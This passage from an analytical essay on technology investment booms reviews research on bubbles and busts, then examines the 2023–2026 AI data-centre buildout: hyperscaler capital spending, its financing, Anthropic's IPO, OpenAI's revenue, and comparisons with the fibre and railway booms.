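|---|---|---|---|
| The technology is new | 6% | 9% | $33 |
| Early results are good | 7% | 9% | $50 |
| The whole economy adopts it | 7.5% | 12% | $22 |

In the last step the share loses 56% of its value, although the outlook for the technology has never been better. Shares in older companies fall too, because everyone now bears the new risk, but they fall less.

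Pástor and Veronesi simulated 50,000 possible histories of a new technology. The economy adopted it in only about 2% of them. In those cases, the new companies' valuations typically climbed and then fell for about five years. In the rest, valuations gradually declined. Across all 50,000 histories, investors on average earned exactly the return they had expected. The rise and fall appears only when someone picks out the successful technologies afterwards, which investors at the time could not do.

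The model implies that the rise and fall should be largest where uncertainty is high and adoption is fast, and that shares in the new technology should move more and more closely with the rest of the market as adoption approaches. Pástor and Veronesi tested this by comparing the Nasdaq with the older American exchanges. A 1% move on the older exchanges typically came with a 1% move on the Nasdaq in 1997 and a 2% move by mid-2002. They found something similar among American railways, whose shares fell 58% between June 1853 and October 1857, while other shares fell 34%. The railway evidence is thin because their data include at most five railway shares with monthly returns before 1848.

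They argue that a theory based on over-excited investors does not explain why new-technology shares would become more sensitive to the whole market. This is their best argument, but the internet test has problems. Their "old economy" is the New York Stock Exchange, which listed some of the boom's main companies, including Lucent, Corning and America Online. That may explain part of why the two groups of shares moved more closely together. They also have no independent date for when the economy adopted the internet. They infer 2002 from share prices and from a rise in productivity growth after that year, but growth in output per hour had already picked up around 1995.

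A bigger gap for the study of overbuilding is that the model does not include a building boom, since its new companies use a negligible amount of capital. Pástor and Veronesi say they cannot explain the heavy investment that often accompanies technological revolutions, and they give unused fibre as an example of overinvestment. Doms's model of IT spending estimates how much equipment companies should have bought but leaves out share prices. Pástor and Veronesi also allow that irrationality may have contributed. The telecom executives who were still saying that traffic was doubling every 100 days, two years after published measurements had contradicted the claim, do not look like the careful learners in the model.

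### Fifty-eight innovations, with and without bubbles

Perez, Pástor and Veronesi all started from famous booms. Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch, who also worked on the study of dot-com survival, compare this with studying only the racehorses that won. If every winner ate oats, that is evidence for oats only if the losers ate something else. In *Bubbles and Crashes*, Goldfarb and Kirsch took 58 major innovations from between 1850 and 1970, drawn from earlier research on long economic cycles, and asked which had led to speculation. They read old newspapers, pieced together share prices where no index existed, and estimated how easily ordinary people could buy shares in each period.

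They conclude that four conditions make a bubble more likely. One is uncertainty about how anyone will make money. In the early 1920s nobody knew whether the profits in radio would come from broadcasting, selling sets or making transmitters, so investors could bet on all three.

Another is the existence of pure plays, publicly traded companies whose fortunes depend almost entirely on the new technology. Goldfarb told Maryland Today that it was hard to invest in electric cars except through Tesla, because someone who buys Ford shares is also buying a large business in other vehicles.

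Bubbles also need a story that leads investors to share the same beliefs. Charles Lindbergh's flight across the Atlantic in 1927 provided one for aviation, and 127 flotations of aircraft and airline companies followed. Polyester and the laser had no comparable event, and neither had a boom.

The last condition is an influx of novice investors, who may be new to investing or only to that kind of asset. Venture firms less than five years old made 10% of venture investments in the early 1990s and 40% by 2000. By this definition, the software investors who moved into solar panels and biofuels in 2006 were novices too.

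The online toy shop eToys met all four conditions. In February 2000 its market value was $7.7 billion, 35% more than that of Toys "R" Us, although eToys' sales for all of 1999 were about what Toys "R" Us took in a single day. Its chief executive said it was losing money on purpose to build a brand. It closed in March 2001, by which time its shares had fallen from $86 to 9 cents.

Goldfarb and Kirsch compare how investors financed electric lighting in Cleveland and London. Charles Brush lit a Cleveland square with electric arc lamps in 1879. Wealthy local businessmen financed his company and its offshoots, and mostly held their shares for the long term. In London, British electrical companies raised about £7 million in the first five months of 1882, and a crash followed. The London exchange listed small companies and settled trades every two weeks, so people could order shares they could not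 afford and hope to sell them before payment was due. In New York, buyers had to settle the next day.

The aftermath in London also fits Perez's theory poorly. New rules did follow the crash, but Goldfarb and Kirsch say the rules slowed the spread of electric lighting, partly because the gas companies influenced them. London's streets stayed dark into the 1890s, when Paris and New York already had electric light.

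Goldfarb and Kirsch took the good precaution of testing their conditions, once fixed, on a second group of 30 more recent innovations, including the internet, liquid crystal displays and laparoscopic surgery.

Their definition of a bubble is the weak point. They call any large rise and fall in prices a "boom and bust episode", and count it as a bubble only if novices arrived in large numbers and a recognisable story was circulating. Two of the four supposed causes are therefore part of the definition, so they will be present in every bubble. It would be more informative to test how well the conditions predict price falls alone. Judging whether a story existed is also partly subjective, and a researcher who already knows that radio shares collapsed will probably find one more easily in the newspapers of the 1920s.

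Goldfarb and Kirsch do not claim that their conditions are necessary or sufficient. Expensive slumps can happen without them. The chip slump of 2001, for example, owed much to stockpiling and duplicate orders by professional buyers trying to secure supplies.

### Three booms in four

The share of comparable booms that ended in a bust, known as the base rate, is a more useful starting point than the few well-known crashes with which most arguments about booms begin. An essay in Fortune (2026), for example, compares projected AI spending of $800 billion to $1 trillion a year with 19th-century railways and 1990s fibre, with the warning that such numbers "did not end well".

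William Gildea has tried to calculate how often technology booms end in a bust. He studied nearly 800 technologies over three centuries and found about 200 booms that needed a physical buildout. Warren and Gildea (2026), in *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, report that three in four of these booms ended in a bust, including those in British bicycle making in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s. In the busts, share prices fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak.

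The median fall of 58% applies only to the busts. About 150 of the 200 booms went bust, and half of those fell by more than that, so about three in eight of all booms ended that badly. After a 58% fall, the price is still 42% of its peak, so anyone who had bought below that level was still ahead.

*The AI Boom Is Bound to Bust* cites a study that found almost the same proportion, with 37 of 51 innovations from the 19th and 20th centuries (73%) leading to bubbles. But this is the share of innovations that had a bubble, while Gildea's figure is the share of booms that ended badly. Fewer than one in five of his nearly 800 technologies went through a buildout bust. Some of the others may have had booms that needed no building, but much of the difference probably comes from how the innovations were chosen, since a list of 51 is likely to contain mostly famous ones.

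The results also depend on how a boom and a bust are defined. Warren and Gildea's article defines neither and refers readers to a longer study, *Borrowed Time*. The time window matters because the American railway shares in Pástor and Veronesi's data took more than four years to fall 58%, and the drop over three years would be smaller. Any count based on share prices also leaves out companies that failed while still private, such as Solyndra and Better Place, and so would miss much of the clean-tech bust.

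### Hindsight and missing cases

A count of past booms can overstate how often they end in a bust, because a crash makes a boom memorable. Historians write books about railway mania, but they may not regard a period of heavy building that ended in steady profits as a boom. If Gildea's list misses 100 such quiet booms, its 150 busts would be out of 300 booms instead of 200, and the rate would drop from 75% to 50%. Nobody knows how many are missing, so the example shows only how much the rate could change.

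Other errors make booms look safer than they are. Booms still under way have had less time to fail, so counting them as successes lowers the measured rate of busts. A share index that drops bankrupt companies can understate losses, which would make the measured median fall too small.

The cases are also not independent. The crash of 2000 hit dot-coms, long-haul fibre, optical parts and network equipment together. A list with a separate entry for each counts the same crash several times, so 150 busts may provide much less evidence than 150 unrelated failures would. If many of Gildea's busts cluster around a few general crashes, the chance of a bust depends heavily on whether the wider economy runs into trouble.

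Looking at what kind of boom is under way may give a better estimate than the base rate alone. Warren and Gildea say that past busts tended to have pure-play shares, outside money (much of it borrowed) and building that ran ahead of paying customers. These traits help predict a bust only if they were less common in successful booms. For example, if 90% of busts and 60% of successful booms had pure-play shares, finding them in a new boom would raise the chance of a bust only from 75% to 82%. If 90% of successful booms had them too, finding them would not change the estimate.

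An industry with a high chance of a bust is also not necessarily a bad investment. Wang and Chen cite research showing that industries whose share prices have risen sharply are more likely to crash, but do not on average earn lower returns afterwards. If six out of ten such industries lost half their value and the other four doubled, most would have crashed, but someone who had invested equally in all ten would be up 10%.

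The base rate is even harder to use because the peak of a boom is obvious only later. Quinn (2021) gives the example of Netscape, the web browser company whose 1995 flotation helped start the dot-com boom. The New York Times called its investors "juvenile", but those who bought at the end of the first day earned 35% a year until AOL acquired the company in 1999. AOL paid in its own shares, so these investors kept that gain only if they sold before the crash.

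## The AI buildout from 2023 to December 2026

The AI buildout began after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Large technology companies rushed to buy the chips used to train and run such systems. Much of the money has come from Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Investors call these four hyperscalers because they build data centres on the largest scale. At first they paid out of their own earnings. By the autumn of 2026, three of the four were spending more cash than their businesses brought in, and AI shares were falling.

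### Four years of spending

The four companies' reported capex totaled roughly $150 billion in 2023, $250 billion in 2024 and $410 billion in 2025. Their forecasts for 2026 total nearly three times the 2024 figure, as Chang (2026) notes in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*. If they spend that much, 2026 will account for almost half of the four-year total.

Alphabet's capital spending has grown faster than the group's. It spent $52.5 billion in 2024 and planned $91–93 billion for 2025, according to Reuters' *Alphabet hikes capex again after earnings beat on strong ad, cloud demand* (2025). It expects to spend about $200 billion in 2026.

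The companies also raised their spending plans during 2026. The table shows the forecasts, in billions of dollars, that Fitzgerald collected at three points in the year. The January figure for Microsoft is Fitzgerald's estimate.

| Company | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140+ | 175 | 170 |
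| Total | 640+ | 720–745 | 720–740 |

The small cut in October seems to reflect supply delays rather than weaker demand. Microsoft lowered its forecast because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, and its finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). The four had spent just over $515 billion by the end of September, so their forecasts imply another $205–225 billion in the last quarter.

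Fitzgerald thinks the total will probably reach $1 trillion in 2027, but the companies have so far offered only phrases such as "meaningfully more". *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) gives an expected total of $300 billion for Alphabet alone that year, though Alphabet has said only that the increase will be significant.

These totals measure AI spending imperfectly. Amazon's figure includes warehouses and delivery equipment, and only about $51 billion of its $78.7 billion in the third quarter went to its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Meta's forecast includes repayments on finance leases, which are long leases that accountants treat as if the company had borrowed money to buy the asset. But the totals exclude capacity that the four companies rent from others, and everything that chip-rental companies, AI developers and Chinese firms build for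 themselves.

Computing power has grown faster than spending. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. The four companies' capex has grown 60–80% a year. If other buyers' spending grew at a similar rate, each dollar bought perhaps 40–50% more computing power than a year earlier.

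Capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, has grown even faster, largely because newer chips suit that work better. Epoch AI's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year...* (November 2026) estimates that this capacity, counted across all chips sold to date, grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Epoch AI expects the growth to slow.

### What the money buys

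Alphabet reported that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went on servers and networking equipment, which it generally depreciates over six years. The other 35% went on data centres, whose parts have useful lives of seven to 40 years.

S&P Global (2026) reported an earlier breakdown in July that grouped the spending differently, with about 60% of Alphabet's planned spending for the year going to servers and 40% to data centres and networking equipment together. If the share for servers was about the same in both breakdowns, $100 of spending buys roughly $60 of servers, $5 of networking equipment and $35 of data centre.

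Each server holds several AI chips and a large amount of fast memory. The networking equipment connects thousands of servers so that they can train one model together. Data-centre spending covers land, buildings, and the transformers, backup generators and cooling that keep the servers running. Electricity is a running cost, so it does not appear in capex.

Alphabet designs many of its own chips, called TPUs, and so avoids paying Nvidia's profit margin on them. A company that buys its chips from Nvidia may therefore spend a larger share of its budget on servers than Alphabet does.

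In September 2026 the largest AI data centre in operation by power capacity was Colossus 2 in Tennessee, owned by the rocket company SpaceX. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* estimates that its computing equipment alone could draw 946 megawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

### Running out of spare cash

Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in minus its capex. The four companies' combined free cash flow fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. Amazon's fell from $14.8 billion to negative $42.4 billion. Meta's was negative $2.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026).

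Alphabet is the clearest example of a very profitable company spending more cash than it generates. Its operating profit rose 30% to $40.6 billion in the third quarter, but its capex was $51.4 billion, 121% of its operating cash flow (Rijo 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Profit held up because depreciation that quarter was only $8.4 billion.

Alphabet's $9.1 billion deficit came partly from spending on data centres and partly from unpaid customer bills, growing inventory, tax payments and similar items, which absorbed $17.4 billion of cash after supplying $3.8 billion a year earlier. Without that outflow, Alphabet's operations would have brought in about $59.7 billion, $8.4 billion more than its capex. But its forecast for the year implies fourth-quarter capex of $63–73 billion, which is more than even that $59.7 billion.

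Alphabet raised more than it needed to cover the gap. During the quarter it borrowed $28.7 billion by selling notes, sold $12.4 billion of new shares and bought back none. In June it had announced an $84.8 billion share sale, including $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway. Luke Lango, an independent analyst whom Gerut quotes, called this a "how do we pay for it" problem rather than a lack of customers.

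### Leases, private credit and loans against chips

Leases let a company use a data centre without paying to build it. Meta owns 20% of two data-centre projects, in Louisiana and Texas, that should cost $41 billion together. Meta supplies $8.2 billion of that and other investors supply the rest. It will rent the Texas site from 2028 and the Louisiana site from 2029, so most of the construction cost never enters its capex and reaches its accounts later as lease payments. Meta announced in October 2025 that funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own the other 80% of the Louisiana project. Blue Owl specialises in private credit, or lending by investment funds instead of by banks or buyers of public bonds.

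Companies have also committed to future spending that is not yet debt. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of purchase commitments for equipment, energy and other supplies, and $152 billion of obligations that were mostly leases yet to begin. Together these exceeded the $1,003 billion of assets on its balance sheet. The commitments run over several years and will bring equipment and capacity in return, but they leave the company less room to cut spending quickly than its yearly forecasts suggest.

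Chip-rental companies have no other business, such as a search engine or online shop, to finance their purchases, so they have borrowed from the start. CoreWeave, one of the largest, announced a $2.3 billion loan in August 2023, with its Nvidia chips as collateral, and a $7.5 billion loan in May 2024. The investment firms Blackstone and Magnetar led both loans.

In a hypothetical loan of this kind, a chip-rental company signs a customer that agrees to pay $35 million a year for four years, then borrows $80 million towards $100 million of chips. Running the chips costs $8 million a year, which leaves $27 million to repay the loan. Four equal annual payments at 10% interest come to $25.2 million each, so the contract just covers them. If the customer stops paying after one year, the lender is still owed about $63 million. To get its money back, it must find another customer at a similar price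 or sell the year-old chips for 63% of their original cost. The lender therefore relies mainly on the customer and only secondarily on the chips, whose useful life is disputed.

### Investing in a customer

In circular financing, a chip maker or cloud company invests in a customer that then buys from it. A large example came in November 2026, when the AI developer Anthropic sold shares to the public. Seven business partners, including Google and Nvidia, agreed to buy $26 billion of additional shares at the same price, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026). Anthropic trains and runs its models on chips from both companies, and it planned to spend part of the money it raised on more computing infrastructure. Some of the $26 billion will therefore probably return to the investors as sales.

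The partners' shares carry no votes. They generally become ordinary voting shares if a partner sells them to an unrelated buyer, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that US companies file before listing.

An earlier deal tied investment to purchases more directly. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Anthropic in turn committed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft, running on Nvidia chips.

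Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a customer, which spends all of it on chips that cost $4 billion to make. The chip maker reports $10 billion of sales and $6 billion of profit. Its cash has fallen by $4 billion and it owns a $10 billion stake in the customer, so it loses money overall only if the stake ends up worth less than $4 billion. This can be a good deal for the chip maker, but as with vendor financing, its sales figure is a poor guide to demand.

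Anthropic's circular funding looks modest next to its ordinary business. The $26 billion would cover about four and a half months of operating expenses at the third-quarter rate, while revenue from paying customers was $17 billion in that quarter alone. Circular funding matters more at a company with little revenue. It also matters more when growth depends on new investment every year, and Anthropic has promised far more future spending than its current sales could support.

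A supplier that holds shares in AI companies can report higher profits when their valuations rise and lower profits when they fall, even if its own sales don't change. Alphabet recorded an $8.7 billion paper loss on its shareholdings in the third quarter of 2026, after a gain of almost $11 billion a year earlier. Lango attributed the loss to Alphabet's stake in SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI.

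### Cloud revenue and Anthropic's accounts

Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in a year, to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its operating profit was about $11 billion, or 36.2% of revenue. Part of the growth came from selling complete TPU systems, which brings in money once, whereas renting out the same chips would spread it over years. Revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, rose 48%. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that AWS could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

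Adding cloud revenue to the AI developers' revenue would count some money twice. If a bank pays Anthropic $100 and Anthropic pays Google $60 for the computing behind the service, Anthropic and Google together report $160 of revenue, but the bank has spent only $100.

Anthropic had revenue of $4.6 billion in 2025 and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Its quarterly growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, when it took in $17 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Lower prices in new versions of its models and contractual discounts cost it about $600 million of revenue between the two quarters.

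Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. It attributed the loss mainly to the high price of computing capacity bought at short notice, which cost $5 billion that quarter, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The loss also included a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations to charity. Excluding that charge and share-based pay, the adjusted operating profit was about 15% of revenue, down from 19% in the second quarter.

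Anthropic's net loss for the nine months was far larger, at $104 billion, but most of this was an accounting effect. The company had sold convertible notes. When its value rises, so does the value of the shares it would have to give the noteholders, and accounting rules require it to record the increase as a loss. The company pays no cash, but existing shareholders end up owning a smaller percentage of it when the notes convert.

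Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which equals about thirteen years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. It expects to replace expensive short-term capacity with cheaper long-term contracts. At the end of September, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. It is still unclear whether AI revenue can cover costs on this scale.

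### OpenAI's $50 billion, or $70 billion

The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (December 2026). Annualised revenue is usually the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

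Both could be partly right. An annual rate of $50 billion is about $4.2 billion a month. OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter, an average of $3.3 billion a month, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). If sales stay at $4.2 billion a month, fourth-quarter revenue will be $12.5 billion, 25% more than in the third, even with no growth after September. The quarterly results would not show the pause until early 2027.

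OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, so by that measure it spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. Adjusted figures usually leave out some costs, such as stock-based pay, so the loss under standard accounting rules was probably larger.

In September the press had widely reported a much higher annualised figure of $70 billion. Axios explained the difference in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (October 2026). The higher figure counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use an OpenAI model, and the cloud company keeps $30 (an invented share). OpenAI reports $100 of revenue and a $30 cost under the full method, and $70 of revenue under the other. Its profit or loss is the same, but the full method makes the company look larger and its margin thinner.

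This makes OpenAI and Anthropic hard to compare. Scaling OpenAI's third-quarter revenue of $10 billion by the ratio of $70 billion to $50 billion gives about $14 billion on Anthropic's method, still below Anthropic's $17 billion. This correction is rough because the ratio for the quarter could have been different.

A fast-growing company's annualized revenue also depends on the period used to calculate it. Multiplying Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by four gives $68 billion a year. If sales grew steadily through the quarter at the 47% quarterly rate, September revenue would have been about $6.4 billion, or $77 billion a year. Neither figure is a forecast, since a company that charges by usage can lose revenue as quickly as it gains it.

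### Anthropic goes public

Anthropic raised $65 billion in its last private funding round, in May 2026, at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Technopolis News' *Anthropic reportedly prices IPO at $83 a share, above its range* (2026). It planned to sell 825 million shares at $70–78 each in its initial public offering, but on 18 November it sold 980 million at $83, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion.

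Anthropic's initial public offering raised $81.3 billion, the most of any IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). SpaceX had set the previous record of $75 billion in June. Other reports give $79.4 billion for Anthropic, the company's share before fees, because existing shareholders sold about 23.6 million of the shares and kept roughly $2 billion.

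Anthropic's new valuation was 55% above May's, partly because it included the new money. Without the $79.4 billion and the partners' $26 billion, it was about $1.4 trillion, 45% more than in May. The full valuation was below the $2 trillion that Anthropic had reportedly sought a few months earlier.

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion, and closed at $97.17, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). The close was 17% above the offer price and 13% below the opening price.

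*Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives a lower value for the company at the close than the $1.5 trillion reported at the offer price, although the shares had risen. The two figures appear to count different numbers of shares. The $1.5 trillion was fully diluted, meaning it included shares the company would have to issue if holders of options and similar rights used them. At the offer price of $83, it implies about 18 billion shares. The $1.3 trillion implies only about 13.4 billion, presumably the shares that already existed. On the larger count, the company was worth about $1.75 trillion at the close.

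The public bought only about 5% of the fully diluted shares, so trading in those shares set the price of the whole company. If many existing shareholders want to sell later, the price may have to fall to attract enough buyers.

OpenAI is still private and plans to list in 2027. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said demand for AI shares far exceeded supply (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Altman has an interest in that being true, but Anthropic had just sold more shares than it planned, at a higher price, on a day when the rest of the market was weak.

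### The autumn sell-off

AI shares had begun to fall sharply before Anthropic listed. On 29 October Alphabet's shares had their worst day ever, falling almost 13% and cutting the company's market value by $500 billion. Its cloud revenue had doubled, but Google Search revenue grew by 12%, below the 15% analysts had expected, and free cash flow was negative for the second quarter in a row. Amazon's shares fell about 7% after it published its results that evening.

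On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% to 24,315, leaving it about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (November 2026). Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026) reported that investors worried about how companies would finance the buildout and what it would earn. They also feared that the Democrats' midterm victory would slow the construction of data centres, which had become unpopular.

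Journalists' explanations for a single day's fall are usually guesses, because millions of people trade for their own reasons. The companies' results a week earlier are better evidence, since investors could compare similar businesses at almost the same moment. Microsoft's shares rose about 4% in after-hours trading on 28 October, although it too planned to spend $170 billion in 2026. Its profits had beaten forecasts, and its capex for the quarter was lower than analysts had predicted. Investors sold the companies whose older businesses had disappointed and whose cash no longer covered their spending, but they do not seem to have punished heavy spending in itself.

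Trouble at Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, added to the uncertainty. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after reports about his personal conduct, and the board reinstated him less than two weeks later, on 23 November, according to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (November 2026). The Nasdaq Composite fell another 2.3% on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, when the main American share indexes reached seven-month lows.

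Chip shares fell more than the rest of the market. The PHLX index, which tracks the largest chip companies, lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (December 2026). The Nasdaq Composite fell again on 4 December and closed at 24,187, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens...* (December 2026). That was only 0.5% below its close on 5 November.

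## Where the AI buildout resembles the precedents and where it does not

The AI buildout looks riskier than the fibre boom because it is larger and its equipment ages faster. Its customers and sources of funding look safer, although the builders relied much more on outside money in 2026 than before. Its order books resemble those of the equipment makers in 2000. The problems that ruined clean-tech start-ups affect only some AI companies.

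### Size

Whether the AI buildout is bigger than the boom of the late 1990s depends on which spending is counted. *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast as the Housing Boom* (Slok, 2026) puts the hyperscalers' capex at 0.3% of US GDP in 2019 and 1.4% in 2025, and analysts expect about 3% in each year from 2027 to 2029. Telecom investment peaked at 1.2% in 2000. October forecasts from Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft put their 2026 spending at about 2.3% of GDP, nearly twice the telecom peak.

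The share is also rising much faster. On Slok's figures, it will grow by 0.85 percentage points a year between 2025 and 2027. Housing investment's share grew by 0.5 points a year in its fastest phase, from 2002 to 2005, and telecom's by about 0.15.

This comparison makes the AI boom look larger than it is. The hyperscalers' capex includes data centres abroad and Amazon's warehouses, while the telecom figure leaves out the computers and software that other American companies were buying in the 1990s. Total US business investment in information-processing equipment and software was 4.4% of GDP in the second quarter of 2025, just under the peak of 4.6% in late 2000, according to a Bloomberg column by Justin Fox republished by Advisor Perspectives.

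That total has almost certainly since passed its old peak. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) puts computers, telecom equipment and data-centre buildings at 2.5% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 1.3% from 2009 to 2024. Most of the increase came after 2024, while software spending kept growing at its earlier pace. *U.S. economy hits pivotal milestone* (Ma, 2026) reported that investment in data centres and other information-processing hardware now exceeds investment in housing.

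Businesses have spent a growing share of GDP on technology for decades, so a record share is not alarming in itself. The size of the rise is a better measure of a boom. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), in *Financing the AI boom*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, found that AI investment had added about 1% of GDP by mid-2025, half as much as IT investment added in the 1990s. Klein's figures imply a rise of about 1.2 points by late 2026, well short of the 1990s boom. If Slok's forecasts are right, the AI boom will overtake it in 2027.

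One of the largest estimates is in Van Nieuwerburgh's *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026), a paper for the Brookings Institution. It projects $10.3 trillion of US investment between 2025 and 2032, or 3.6% of GDP a year, which would exceed the railway, highway and telecom booms. But this compares a forecast with historical spending, and the forecast has already risen from $8.2 trillion, or 2.8% of GDP a year, in the March 2026 draft. Even half the newer GDP share would be more than twice the 0.8% that the March draft gives for telecom between 1996 and 2003, though less than the 2.4% for the railways between 1865 and 1890.

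Early figures for a boom can also be wrong. Official data published in 2001 put the annual growth rate of business investment in early 2000 at 19.1%, but today's data put it at 14.4% (Chinn 2026, *Nonresidential Fixed Investment in the DotCom Boom/Bust*).

A large part of AI spending also goes abroad. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that imports of computers and chips subtracted about as much from US growth as investment in computers and software added. If the spending stopped, Asian chipmakers would bear much of the loss, and US output would fall by less than the capex totals suggest.

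The AI boom is already bigger than the telecom boom and is closer in scale to the whole IT boom of the 1990s. The evidence for 2026 is strong because the companies report their spending, but the claim that AI will far exceed every earlier boom depends on forecasts.

### Demand

Falling prices were the clearest sign of the fibre glut, but rents for AI chips rose in 2026. The price of a one-year contract for Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, rose from about $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to about $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes customers competing to pay $14 an hour for the newer B200. Digital Citizen also reported rising rents for the B200, the H100 and the older A100.

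A shortage shows only that buyers want more than suppliers can deliver today, and they may want much less once suppliers catch up. Cisco's customers waited months for routers in 2000, shortly before its orders collapsed. What customers pay for AI services is therefore better evidence of lasting demand.

Warren and Gildea, writing for the research firm Exponential View, estimate that AI infrastructure revenue covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service, so AI companies, unlike those in past busts, have not yet built ahead of paying customers. Revenue would have to grow by 64% a year to cover the cost of the data centres companies have committed to for the next two years.

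Two years at that rate would multiply revenue by about 2.7, so today's $143 of revenue for every $100 of yearly cost would become about $385. If "cover" means that revenue only matches cost, yearly cost would nearly quadruple in those two years and today's 43% margin over cost would disappear.

Growth of 64% a year is about 13% a quarter. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter of 2026, but OpenAI's annualised revenue barely moved between September and November. In June, Exponential View estimated that annual AI revenue outside China was about $175 billion and growing by about 200% a year, according to *AI季度收入首超折旧成本，万亿美元算力豪赌步入回报验证期？* (李, 2026), a Chinese article about its report. Growth could therefore slow a great deal and still be fast enough.

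The cost side of the estimate is less certain because Warren and Gildea do not define yearly cost. Exponential View's June report compared revenue with depreciation alone. Van Nieuwerburgh's construction costs show how much the definition matters. A one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion, with $28 billion for computing equipment and $13 billion for buildings and power supply. If the equipment lasts five years and the buildings and power supply last 20, depreciation is $6.25 billion a year.

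Repaying the $41 billion over the same periods at 8% interest takes about $8.3 billion a year. Electricity, at an assumed 7 cents a kilowatt-hour, adds $0.6 billion. The total is about 143% of depreciation. So if the estimate counts only depreciation, today's data centres earn just enough to pay for construction, power and an ordinary return, with nothing left for staff or repairs.

The source of the revenue is also unclear. If it includes what AI developers pay for computing, some of it comes from their investors. OpenAI's adjusted costs, for example, were about twice its revenue in the third quarter. In 2000, many customers of telecom equipment makers were also spending money they had raised from investors.

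Longer-range forecasts imply a need for more revenue. EconoTimes' *Model Puts Mature Revenue Need at $3.55 Trillion for U.S. AI Capacity* (2026) reports a Columbia Business School estimate that US data centres built by 2032 will eventually need $3.55 trillion in yearly revenue. *$6T in annual AI revenue needed to pay off data center investments* (Cooter, 2026) reports a higher figure. To get from $175 billion in mid-2026 to $3.55 trillion by the end of 2032, revenue would have to grow by about 59% a year for six and a half years, a rate that few industries of that size have sustained for that long.

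Sceptics have made bad forecasts too. Futurism's *Cloud Burn* reported investor Harris Kupperman's prediction that the AI data centres built in 2025 would bring in $15–20 billion a year against $40 billion of depreciation. By early 2026, the industry's revenue exceeded the depreciation on all its data centres, according to Exponential View's figures.

Demand is the clearest difference between AI and fibre, and the evidence of demand is fairly strong for the data centres already running. For data centres still on order, the shortage of 2000 is a closer parallel than the unused fibre.

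### How long the equipment lasts

Suppose a company spends $100 on AI capacity, $60 of it on chips that last five years and $40 on buildings and power supply that last 20. If customers arrive five years late, the chips will be fully depreciated and the buildings and power supply will have 15 years left, so $30 of book value will remain. A company that had spent the $100 on fibre with a 25-year life would still have $80. The split is hypothetical but close to real costs, since Van Nieuwerburgh attributes about two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus to computing equipment.

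The customers lose less than the company does. If each dollar buys 40% more computing power every year, which is roughly the recent pace, computing that cost $60 will cost about $11 five years later. Someone can then refill the buildings at that price, but the original investors have still lost their $60.

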